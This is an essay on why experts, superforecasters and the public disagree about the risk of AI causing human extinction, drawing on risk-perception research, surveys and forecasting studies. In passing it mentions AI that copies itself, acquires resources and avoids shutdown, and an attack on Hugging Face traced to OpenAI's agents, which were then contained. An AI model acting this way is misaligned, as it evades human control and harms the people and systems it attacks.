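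Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics. If there were none by 2030, the concerned group would be reassured, because AI would have progressed for years without that danger appearing. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

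Some invented numbers show why even a good crux may do so little. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

*P* = *q* × *P*(if yes) + (1 − *q*) × *P*(if no)

Suppose a concerned participant at 20% thinks there is a 40% chance of a "yes", which would raise her estimate to 26%. A "no" must then lower it to 16%. A sceptic at 0.12% thinks there is a 10% chance of a "yes", which would multiply his estimate by five, but only to 0.6%. A "yes" would widen the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to about 25, and a "no" would still leave them about 16 points apart. Someone who starts with a very low estimate needs either an extraordinary piece of evidence or many ordinary ones to reach a high one.

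The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to the evidence the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023. But it would not settle this question, because OpenAI contained its agents once it had traced the attack to them. Nobody has published new forecasts from the same 22 people, so it isn't known whether the attack changed their views.

Most of the sceptics among those 22 people were superforecasters, so the group is not a sample of AI researchers. Two groups of AI researchers might agree more, or argue about different things, such as whether current methods can produce AGI.

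The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' most important cruxes were mainly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about deadly new technologies and AI that visibly sought power. An alignment breakthrough could therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views, since the sceptics had never thought humanity's survival depended on alignment.

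## How lay and expert judgements of risk differ

In the 1970s, psychologists began testing the common assumption that when the public fears a technology more than its experts do, the public has the facts wrong. They did so largely because of nuclear power, which many engineers thought very safe and many other people thought terrifying. Some of their findings help to explain the fear of AI, but the famous early results were less solid than people often think.

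### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 paper in *Science*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk society accepts in return for a technology's benefits. He inferred the answer from people's behaviour. For activities such as skiing, smoking, flying and using electricity, he compared the risk of death per hour with the benefit, which he estimated from what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income.

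Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great when they choose them as when someone else imposes them. He also estimated that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit:

accepted risk ∝ benefit³

By Starr's figures, people accept eight times the risk if the benefit doubles, and a thousand times the risk if they choose it themselves. A skier could therefore consistently object to a chemical plant near her home even if living beside it were a hundred times safer than skiing. Someone willing to board Elon Musk's rocket, with its 10% chance of exploding, would accept only a 0.01% chance of death if another person made the choice for him. Starr studied everyday risks far below 10%, so the rocket example only illustrates how much consent might matter.

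Starr's method assumes that people knew the dangers they lived with and had a real choice. A family beside a refinery may know nothing about its emissions, or may be unable to afford to move. Chosen and imposed risks can also differ in how many people a single accident kills. A fatal skiing accident usually kills one person, while a burst dam can kill hundreds, so part of Starr's factor of 1,000 may reflect fear of disasters rather than anger at having no say.

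### Thirty hazards and four groups

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein questioned 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 students, 25 business and professional people from the Active Club, and 15 experts from around the country who assessed risks for a living. Each person ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky as the safest.

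The table gives each group's ranking of six of the hazards, with 1 as the most risky.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts ranked nuclear power as far less risky than any lay group did, but rated X-rays and swimming as more dangerous than the lay groups did. The lay groups also disagreed with one another. The Active Club ranked nuclear power seven places lower than the League did, and thought pesticides and spray cans were relatively safe.

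Slovic and his co-authors then found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards and compared them with the ratings. The correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring these figures shows that annual deaths accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only 25% to 38% of the variation in the lay groups' ratings. The experts seemed to equate a hazard's risk with its annual deaths.

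Experts' agreement with the death figures does not quite show that their judgements were more accurate than lay people's. For hazards such as handguns, the figures came from counts of victims, but for nuclear power they came from uncertain technical inferences. Experts who had read those estimates would naturally agree with them, even if the estimates were wrong.

### Why nuclear power came first

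The League members and students ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of the 30 hazards, but when the psychologists asked how many people each hazard killed in an average year, both groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure. Overestimating deaths in an average year therefore does not explain why these lay people ranked it first.

Respondents' answers changed when they were asked about a disastrous year. Almost 40% gave figures implying more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter gave figures implying at least 100,000. *Rating the Risks* contrasts these answers with a US government safety study, which estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and that the odds against it in the coming year were about two million to one. That comparison overstates the public's error, because the count of prompt deaths excludes people who would die of cancer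 years later.

All four groups also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people faced the risk voluntarily and whether they could control it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of all nine scales. X-rays, which also involve radiation, aroused much less dread. The League's and students' ratings of risk could be predicted almost perfectly from how much dread a hazard inspired, how likely a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths people expected in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' ratings of risk.

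Slovic extended this work in *Perception of Risk*, which *Science* published in 1987. Across 81 hazards, the characteristics tended to occur together, so he could summarise most of them with two dimensions:

- **Dread risk** is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and when the people in danger are not the people who benefit.
- **Unknown risk** is high when the hazard is new, when people can't observe it, when its harm is delayed and when science doesn't understand it well.

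Nuclear power scored high on both. The higher a hazard scored for dread, the more strongly people wanted governments to reduce and regulate it. Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many passengers may worry the public less than a harmless fault in an unfamiliar system, because the fault suggests that nobody understands the system and that worse may follow. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but many people took it as such a signal.

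The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thinks this research explains much less than its reputation suggests. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argues that it leaves most of the variation in people's perceptions and policy attitudes unexplained, that novelty matters little, and that researchers measured dread badly. He gives little weight to the many replications of this research because nearly all of them used the same method.

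Part of the problem is that the near-perfect prediction in *Rating the Risks* was of a group's average score for each hazard. Dread may explain why people on average fear nuclear power more than swimming without explaining why one neighbour fears nuclear power and another doesn't. The same limit would apply to explaining an individual's worry about AI.

### Whether people misjudge the odds or weigh other things

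There is good evidence that people misjudge how often things happen. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which researchers asked League of Women Voters members and students how often people died from each of 41 causes. They knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare. But they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many, and they thought homicide killed about as many as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many.

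People tend to judge an event as frequent if they can easily remember or imagine examples of it, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. Newspapers supply many of those examples. Two American newspapers carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause closely matched readers' estimates, even after allowing for the true number. This doesn't prove that the papers misled people, since editors may print what already interests their readers. Films can have a similar effect; Slovic and colleagues cite *Jaws*. *The Terminator* may likewise make an AI takeover easier to imagine without making it more likely.

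Estimates also change with the wording of the question. When researchers asked for the death rate from influenza, the typical answer was 393 per 100,000 cases. When they instead said that 80 million people caught it in a normal year and asked how many died, the typical answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. The two rates differ more than sixtyfold, so the answers are unlikely to reflect a settled belief.

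On the other reading, the public counts things that an estimate of deaths leaves out. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that risk analysts usually measure a risk by its expectation value, such as the expected number of deaths. He quotes an analyst on a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year. Its expectation value is

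50,000 × 0.00000001 = 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year,

or one death every 2,000 years. The analyst calculated that this accident contributed only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. Someone who minds losing a whole town more than losing the same number of people one at a time could accept every figure in this calculation and still worry most about the meltdown.

Much research on risk perception has treated expected deaths as the true measure of risk. By that standard, anyone who gives extra weight to fairness, consent or catastrophe appears mistaken about the facts, even if they know them.

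Both readings are partly right about nuclear power. The League members did not think it killed many people in a normal year, so they must have been weighing something else. But some also expected 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year, which is a factual claim that could be wrong.

A person may reasonably find a 1% risk of extinction from AI intolerable because nobody asked for their consent and the loss would be permanent. Those reasons can justify concern, but they are not evidence that the risk is above 1%. Americans who told *Politico*'s pollsters that AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity were making a prediction, and they need evidence for it.

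### Whether experts really differ from everyone else

By 2001 researchers commonly accepted that experts judged risk differently from the public and more accurately. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence for either claim. They criticised the methods of the early studies and found that, in the later ones, the groups also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to affect judgements of risk.

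*Rating the Risks* shows why the choice of experts matters. The 15 risk professionals included a lawyer, a geographer and a biochemist, and probably none of them was an expert on all of handguns, surgery and food colouring. They were experts in assessing risk generally, and how they defined it may explain much of the difference between their judgements and those of lay people. Also, when people are asked how "risky" something is, one person can rate the deaths it causes while another rates how much they dread it.

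Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, tried to avoid both problems. They compared insurance underwriters, whose job includes assessing the risk of death, with university students, and asked both groups about the frequency of life-threatening events. The underwriters did only slightly better, although insurers' extensive records of deaths should have given them a large advantage. Experts on newer hazards have no such records, so there is even less reason to assume that they will be more accurate than lay people.

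Sjöberg argues that experts judge risks much as the public does, except for risks they are responsible for managing, which they judge to be drastically smaller than the public does. The experts may be right, because they know the precautions first-hand. They may also find it hard to admit that their own work is dangerous, or people who think the work is dangerous may choose another career.

AI only partly fits Sjöberg's pattern. AI safety researchers are responsible for reducing the danger, yet they tend to give higher estimates of the risk than other AI researchers, perhaps because worry drew many of them to the work. Company leaders should fit the pattern best, but some of them publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The argument over AI is therefore not between a frightened public and calm experts, which is how some engineers described the argument over nuclear power.

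Rowe and Wright's review means that anyone who claims the public is wrong about AI because it has been wrong about other technologies needs better evidence than the psychometric studies supply. The review does not show that experts and the public agree, because nine flawed studies can fail to detect a real difference.

### Where superhuman AI would fall

Slovic's two dimensions suggest that people would find superhuman AI especially frightening. It would rank near the top for dread because the feared event includes people losing control of it, the harm could kill everyone, and a few companies would impose the danger on billions of people who had not agreed to it. It would also score high on unknown risk because no such system exists yet, its harm lies in the future, and even its developers could not read its goals from the numbers inside it.

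If this placement is right, the public would probably fear superhuman AI whether the chance of extinction was 0.1% or 10%, so the strength of that fear is weak evidence about the odds. The fear is also not evidence against the danger, because a technology that really was catastrophic and poorly understood would score high on both dimensions.

Researchers can compare people's judgements of the risk from car crashes with a count of deaths. No such count exists for extinction caused by superhuman AI, because it has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts with the result. Researchers could use deaths from today's AI products to estimate how dangerous those products are, but they would learn little about the risk from a system that could take power from people.

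Years of safety wouldn't quickly settle whether experts or the public are right. Suppose experts put the chance of extinction at 1% a decade and the public puts it at 10%. The chance of surviving a decade is then 99% on the experts' estimate and 90% on the public's, so surviving one should shift the odds in the experts' favour by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 24 decades for survival to be ten times as likely on the experts' estimate as on the public's, assuming that the risk stayed constant, which few people on either side expect.

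When a hazard is too new or too rare for records, experts rely on models and judgement. One common tool is a fault tree, a diagram that lists the ways something could fail and the causes of each. *Facts vs. Fears* describes a study in which professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience used such a diagram to estimate how often different problems stop a car from starting. Mechanics who saw the full diagram attributed 44% of failures to the starting system, the ignition, mischief and "all other problems" combined. Others saw a version without the first three, so they should have put all 44% under "other", but they put only about 22% there. Ordinary people who saw the shorter version should have put 47% there but put only 14%.

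The mechanics came closer than ordinary people, but they still missed half of what was absent from the diagram. An AI expert who estimates the risk by going through familiar scenarios could likewise overlook dangers that nobody has described. Long lists can also make a risk seem too large. People attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. So someone who reads about five separate AI disasters may judge the danger greater than someone who reads one description that covers them all.

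The physicist John Holdren raised a deeper problem with very low estimates. He argued that reactors were so complicated that an analysis of their safety could easily contain a serious error, which would make a tiny calculated probability meaningless. For example, suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it missed something and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then

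0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 times the official figure. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. The same reasoning counts against near-certainty of disaster, because someone who gives a 99.5% chance of doom must also allow for an error in the argument.

### What Pew found about AI

The largest direct comparison of lay and expert views of AI is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), for which the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Pew recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses, then weighted their answers to match the population. It found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and included only those who lived in the United States and confirmed that their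 work or research related to AI.

Pew found its "experts" through conferences that covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so they are a broader group than the AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole expert population, so Pew could not weight the answers, which represent only the people who replied.

| View | Public | Experts |
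|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |

Despite their optimism, the experts shared several of the public's concerns. Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to improve elections. Sixty-six percent of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Slightly more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and both groups worried more that government would regulate AI too little than too much.

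Some of the remaining difference may come from who the experts are, as Rowe and Wright would suspect. Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive national effect, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure of 56% implies that only about a quarter of the experts were women. If half had been women, and each gender's answers had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect. Gender therefore explains only a small part of the gap, but income, education and other differences might explain more.

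AI experts are also likely to profit from wider use of AI, while a cashier may lose work to it, so experts and the public could both be right about how it will affect them personally. Starr's work would predict that people who expect little benefit will tolerate less risk. Experts' views also differed by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

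Pew asked about AI in general, not about extinction, so its results can't show whether the public overestimates the risk of extinction. Many of the optimistic researchers in AI Impacts' survey saw a real chance of an extremely bad outcome. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed the views of both the public and experts.

### The same scenarios put to both groups

Broad questions let each person imagine a different kind of AI. Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University reduced this problem in *Misalignments in AI Perception* by showing the same 71 short scenarios to 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. The scenarios covered subjects such as medicine, work, art and war. Participants rated how likely, risky and useful each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall.

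On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did, but less risky and more useful. This does not fit well with the idea that ordinary people worry because they exaggerate what AI will be able to do. Pew found a similar gap in expectations about truck drivers, with 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expecting AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs.

The Aachen team also estimated how much perceived risk and benefit contributed to people's overall judgements. Risk counted about half as much as benefit for the public, and about a third as much for the experts. So even if the two groups had agreed on how risky and useful a scenario was, the public would have judged it somewhat more harshly. The study included only 119 experts, all academics, so the exact weights may not apply to people at AI companies. But the difference in weights reflects what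 people care about, so better information about AI would not necessarily remove it.

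## Whether knowing more about AI makes people more worried

If people worry about AI because they understand it, as Geoffrey Hinton suggests China's leaders do, then people who know more about it should worry more. Teaching people about AI should also make them more worried, and the groups that worry most should expect the fastest progress. Researchers have some evidence on each of these predictions, but little of it concerns extinction.

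Whether knowing more about AI makes people more worried may depend on what they know. Someone can understand how a neural network learns without knowing how fast AI is improving, or why some researchers expect it to escape human control.

### How knowledge of AI relates to fear

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel gave 1,000 people a 17-question test on AI. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they feared that AI would make us lose our humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete or weaken people's ability to connect with each other. People who scored lower were more afraid, which is the opposite of what the first prediction implies. They also thought AI was less capable of tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article, so a high opinion of AI's abilities can't explain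 why they feared it more.

Test scores were only weakly linked to fear. Each extra correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear, so a person with 16 correct answers would typically be about 0.7 points less afraid than a person with eight. Judging by the reported statistics, test scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in fear.

The same low scorers were slightly more interested in using AI. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and feel awe at what it did, and they think this explains the greater interest. Most people guess that those who know more about AI are more interested in using it. All 36 senior executives they questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

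Gender or education, rather than knowledge of AI, could explain some of the link between low scores and fear. In another of the team's studies, men scored higher on the test than women, and people with more general knowledge also scored higher. Women also tend to be warier of AI. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of American women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men.

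The relationship between AI knowledge and people's attitudes also depends on what they are asked. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) reports that people with higher AI literacy thought automated medical decisions were fairer and more helpful, but not significantly more or less risky.

None of these tests measured whether people knew the arguments that AI could take over. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning how AI works might reduce worry, while learning about alignment increases it. But different people may also seek out the two kinds of knowledge.

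### A talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He talked for 13 minutes, then answered questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared what attendees believed at the start and end.

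About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceeded "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. They also rated their confidence and said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards they reported how much they had already heard or read about the subject.

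The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The table shows that people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their answers more. It omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
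| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of self-described experts who lowered their estimates were only two people, so they are little evidence of a general pattern among experts.

The rise among newcomers seems to support the second prediction, but the answers people gave before the talk count against the first. If hearing these arguments raises a person's estimate by 12 points and the effect lasts, people who had already heard a lot about them should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and people's estimates before the event, but by the end, people with less familiarity gave higher estimates.

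The effect of such arguments might fade, or people who keep reading might come across good objections. The newcomers may also have been unusual, since someone who knows little about AI risk but attends a talk with that title is probably already anxious. With only 89 people, the survey could easily have missed a modest link between knowledge and worry.

The audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The researchers acknowledge that people chose to come and may have felt some pressure to report more worry after a talk arguing for it.

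Kestin put objections to Soares, including the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The paper calls this a two-sided conversation, but nobody on stage was there to argue the opposing view. An hour with Arvind Narayanan might have lowered the same people's estimates. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after they heard mainly one side.

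The audience survey had no comparison group, and nobody repeated it weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines about extinction are better evidence that alarming information raises worry, because they assigned people at random, but the effect was small.

### What people thought after a balanced briefing

A deliberative poll tries to avoid one-sided persuasion. Organisers survey a broad sample of the public, then give participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts with competing views, and take the survey again.

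Meta and Stanford University have run ten deliberative polls on AI in nine countries. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that in all ten, the share of participants who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after they deliberated. The increase ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Among 319 Americans who discussed AI glasses in November 2025, the share rose from 38.2% to 47.2%.

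Participants heard about AI's problems as well as its benefits. *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in the first round, held in 2023, became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, with agreement rising by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States. Participants in both countries still became more positive about AI overall. Over the same period, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose, from 59.5% to 71.3%.

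These results count against the idea that any balanced information about AI makes people more worried. They are much weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because participants discussed questions such as whether a chatbot should seem human and when smart glasses should record. A participant could decide that AI was useful at work and still think superintelligence would be deadly. Meta, which sells AI products, helped to organise the polls, although an advisory committee vetted the briefings.

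Americans became less positive about AI between the polls. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the American participants saw a positive impact in 2023, but only 38.2% did in 2025. The participants were different people, but the fall is large. Americans had two more years' experience of AI by 2025, and what they learned in daily life does not seem to have reassured them as the briefings did.

### Who expects the fastest progress

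The third prediction is that people worry because they foresee what AI will soon be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows a rough test, because the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

One question was when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Another used the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10.

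| Forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for eight-hour tasks at 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Median forecast of the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Average expected level of importance by 2040 | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The public expected the slowest progress and was the least optimistic about AI's effects, while superforecasters expected the eight-hour milestone soonest and were the most optimistic. If expecting rapid progress were the main source of worry, the public should have been the most optimistic and superforecasters the least.

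The public's two forecasts about time horizons are also hard to reconcile. The median answers imply that an increase from three hours to eight, or about 1.4 doublings, would take about a decade, whereas METR's long-run measurements suggest a doubling every seven months. During the survey, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart with an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would pass eight hours in early 2027, sooner than even the superforecasters expected. Many members of the public probably had no clear idea of the trend when they answered.

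This doesn't show that the public's worry is baseless. A person who expects AI to do a day's programming by 2037 may still fear what it will do by 2050. The public may also expect more harm than experts do from the same level of ability. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of the American public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts.

Group medians can also hide a link between individuals' expectations and their worry. Members of the public who expect fast progress could be the most worried, even though the group as a whole expects slow progress. To check, researchers would need to compare each person's forecast with their fear of extinction. The institute's question about positive effects is an imperfect substitute for that fear. Its public group also consists largely of people who had taken an unusual interest in earlier research, although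 the institute weighted their answers to match the population.

The prediction is more accurate among people who have studied the subject. In the institute's 2023 debate, the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future centuries earlier than the sceptics did. But both groups expected very capable AI by 2100, so expecting it was not enough to make even these people worry.

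### When knowledge drives people apart

Averages can also hide a more complicated effect of knowledge. In a 2012 study in *Nature Climate Change*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested about 1,500 American adults on basic science and skill with numbers, and asked them how serious a risk climate change posed. Overall, people who scored higher were very slightly less concerned.

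That small average combined opposite patterns in two groups. People with higher scores tended to see more risk if they favoured equality and collective responsibility, and less if they favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, so the two groups differed most among their best-informed members.

Kahan's explanation is that people use their reasoning skills partly to defend the views of groups they belong to. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion the group rejects. A good grasp of science makes it easier to find reasons for the group's view.

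Something similar could happen with AI. The finding that AI literacy had no significant relationship with perceived risk in healthcare might mean that knowledge makes no difference, or that it reassures some people and alarms others. Researchers could find out which by checking whether the effect of knowledge depends on a person's values or social circle.

American voters don't yet seem as divided over AI as over climate change. In *Politico*'s September poll, majorities of both Harris and Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If the parties took firmer sides, opinions might diverge fastest among better-informed voters. For people who work in AI, the group that shapes their views may be an employer or a circle of friends who are already worried, like Carlsmith's.

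Kahan's team measured participants' general science knowledge, not their knowledge of the climate, and did not teach them anything. The study therefore does not show that informing people about a risk will polarise them.

### People choose what to study

People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers, and people who are excited by it are more likely to build it. Surveys will therefore find more worry among those who study the dangers than among those who build AI, even if the work itself changes nobody's mind.

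Suppose that of 10,000 students, 2,000 are worried about AI, 3,000 are excited and 5,000 are neither. If 5% of the worried students and 0.5% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 100 worried people and 40 others, so 71% of its recruits are worried. If 10% of the excited students and 2% of everyone else go into building AI, only 40 of those 440 recruits, or 9%, are worried. Worry would then be about eight times as common among safety researchers as among builders. In this example the gap comes entirely from who chose each field, but an observer might conclude that studying AI safety reveals the danger, or that building AI shows how harmless it is.

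People also choose to leave jobs, which changes the views of those who remain. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, average worry among its staff presumably fell slightly. If insiders tend to become worried and then leave, a survey of current employees would miss much of what those insiders learned from their work, while a survey of former employees would overrepresent the worried.

Because of the same difficulty, safety researchers' high risk estimates are weak evidence that understanding AI increases worry, and the optimism of Pew's AI experts is equally weak evidence that it reduces worry.

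### How to separate learning from selection

The best test would be an experiment in which researchers choose at random who learns about AI. They could recruit a representative sample without revealing the subject, measure everyone's views, and pay some of them to take a course on the arguments about AI risk. The others would take an equally long course on something unrelated. Because the groups were chosen at random, any later difference in worry larger than chance could explain would come from the AI course.

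Some people would drop out, and those who stayed might be the ones who found the subject most alarming. Researchers should therefore compare everyone they offered the course with everyone they didn't, including the dropouts. If the offer affects people only by getting them to take the course, then

effect of the course = difference in average worry ÷ difference in the share who took it.

Suppose 60% of those offered the course complete it, nobody in the other group does, and the first group's average p(doom) is three percentage points higher than the other group's. The effect on those who completed it is then 3 ÷ 0.6, or five percentage points.

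Stanford's deliberative polls come fairly close to this design. For the 2023 forum, YouGov asked Americans whether they would like to take part, then assigned 968 of those who were interested to be invited and 389 to a control group. But only 393 of those invited took part, and the organisers didn't send the final survey to the other 575, so the full invited group can't be compared with the full control group.

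A similar poll about extinction would also need many participants. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the country to discuss proposals from Colorado's AI law, with a control group of 273. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, chance alone could produce a nine-point gap between groups of that size, as large as the change among Americans in the poll about AI glasses.

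Deciding what counts as a balanced course would be harder than finding participants. Soares and Narayanan disagree about which facts matter, so a neutral author could favour one of them without meaning to. Each side could write half the course and check the other's half for errors. Some participants could take only one half, which would show whether people respond to the evidence as a whole or to whichever case they hear. The researchers should test what participants learned, ask about extinction separately from everyday harms, and repeat the questions a year later. They should also report whether opinions spread further apart, since Kahan's results suggest the average might not show this.

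A course could not reproduce what someone learns from years of working on AI. An oversubscribed AI safety fellowship could instead choose among its qualified applicants by lottery, and researchers could follow the winners and losers for several years. Applicants would still be unusual people, but the two groups would be unusual in the same ways. An AI company could do the same with an internship. Researchers would have to keep track of people who left the field, since some might leave because of what they had learned.

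## Who can estimate the probability

Most people who want to know how likely AI is to cause human extinction have to rely on someone else's estimate, and those estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who can't judge a subject directly could have good reason to trust one expert over another. He described five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how others rate their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

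### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Listening to experts argue is of limited help, because much of what they say is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning a layperson can't check it. You can follow Yoshua Bengio's argument that an AI with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off. But if one researcher says that inspecting a neural network would reveal such a motive and another denies it, you probably can't tell who is right.

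Goldman suggests watching how experts argue, because one who can rebut every point the other side makes, and whose own points go unanswered, probably knows more. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, since they may only show that someone debates often. This test doesn't favour either side much on AI. In the 2023 debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised, each side could summarise the other's case well, and neither changed its view much.

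Counting heads is also harder than it looks. Goldman shows that if expert X believes a claim, agreement from expert Y adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false).

A guru's devoted followers fail this test because they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong. Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and an expert would endorse it 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her endorsement should raise your estimate to 25%. An endorsement from a second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently should raise it to 50%. If the second expert only repeats what she says, your estimate should stay at 25%, however many others repeat it.

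More than 350 people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but many of them knew the same arguments and some worked together, so they represent fewer than 350 independent opinions. Sceptics influence one another too, and Goldman thinks such influence is very common among people who work in the same field.

Credentials and prizes show what other experts think of someone. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest. Hinton and Bengio fear that machines could take over, but LeCun dismisses the idea. They received the award for their work on neural networks, not for estimating the chance of extinction.

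An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies' commercial motives call for similar caution. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to notice, because the colleagues you might ask for a second opinion share it. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to attract funding. People who study AI's dangers could do this as easily as people who build AI.

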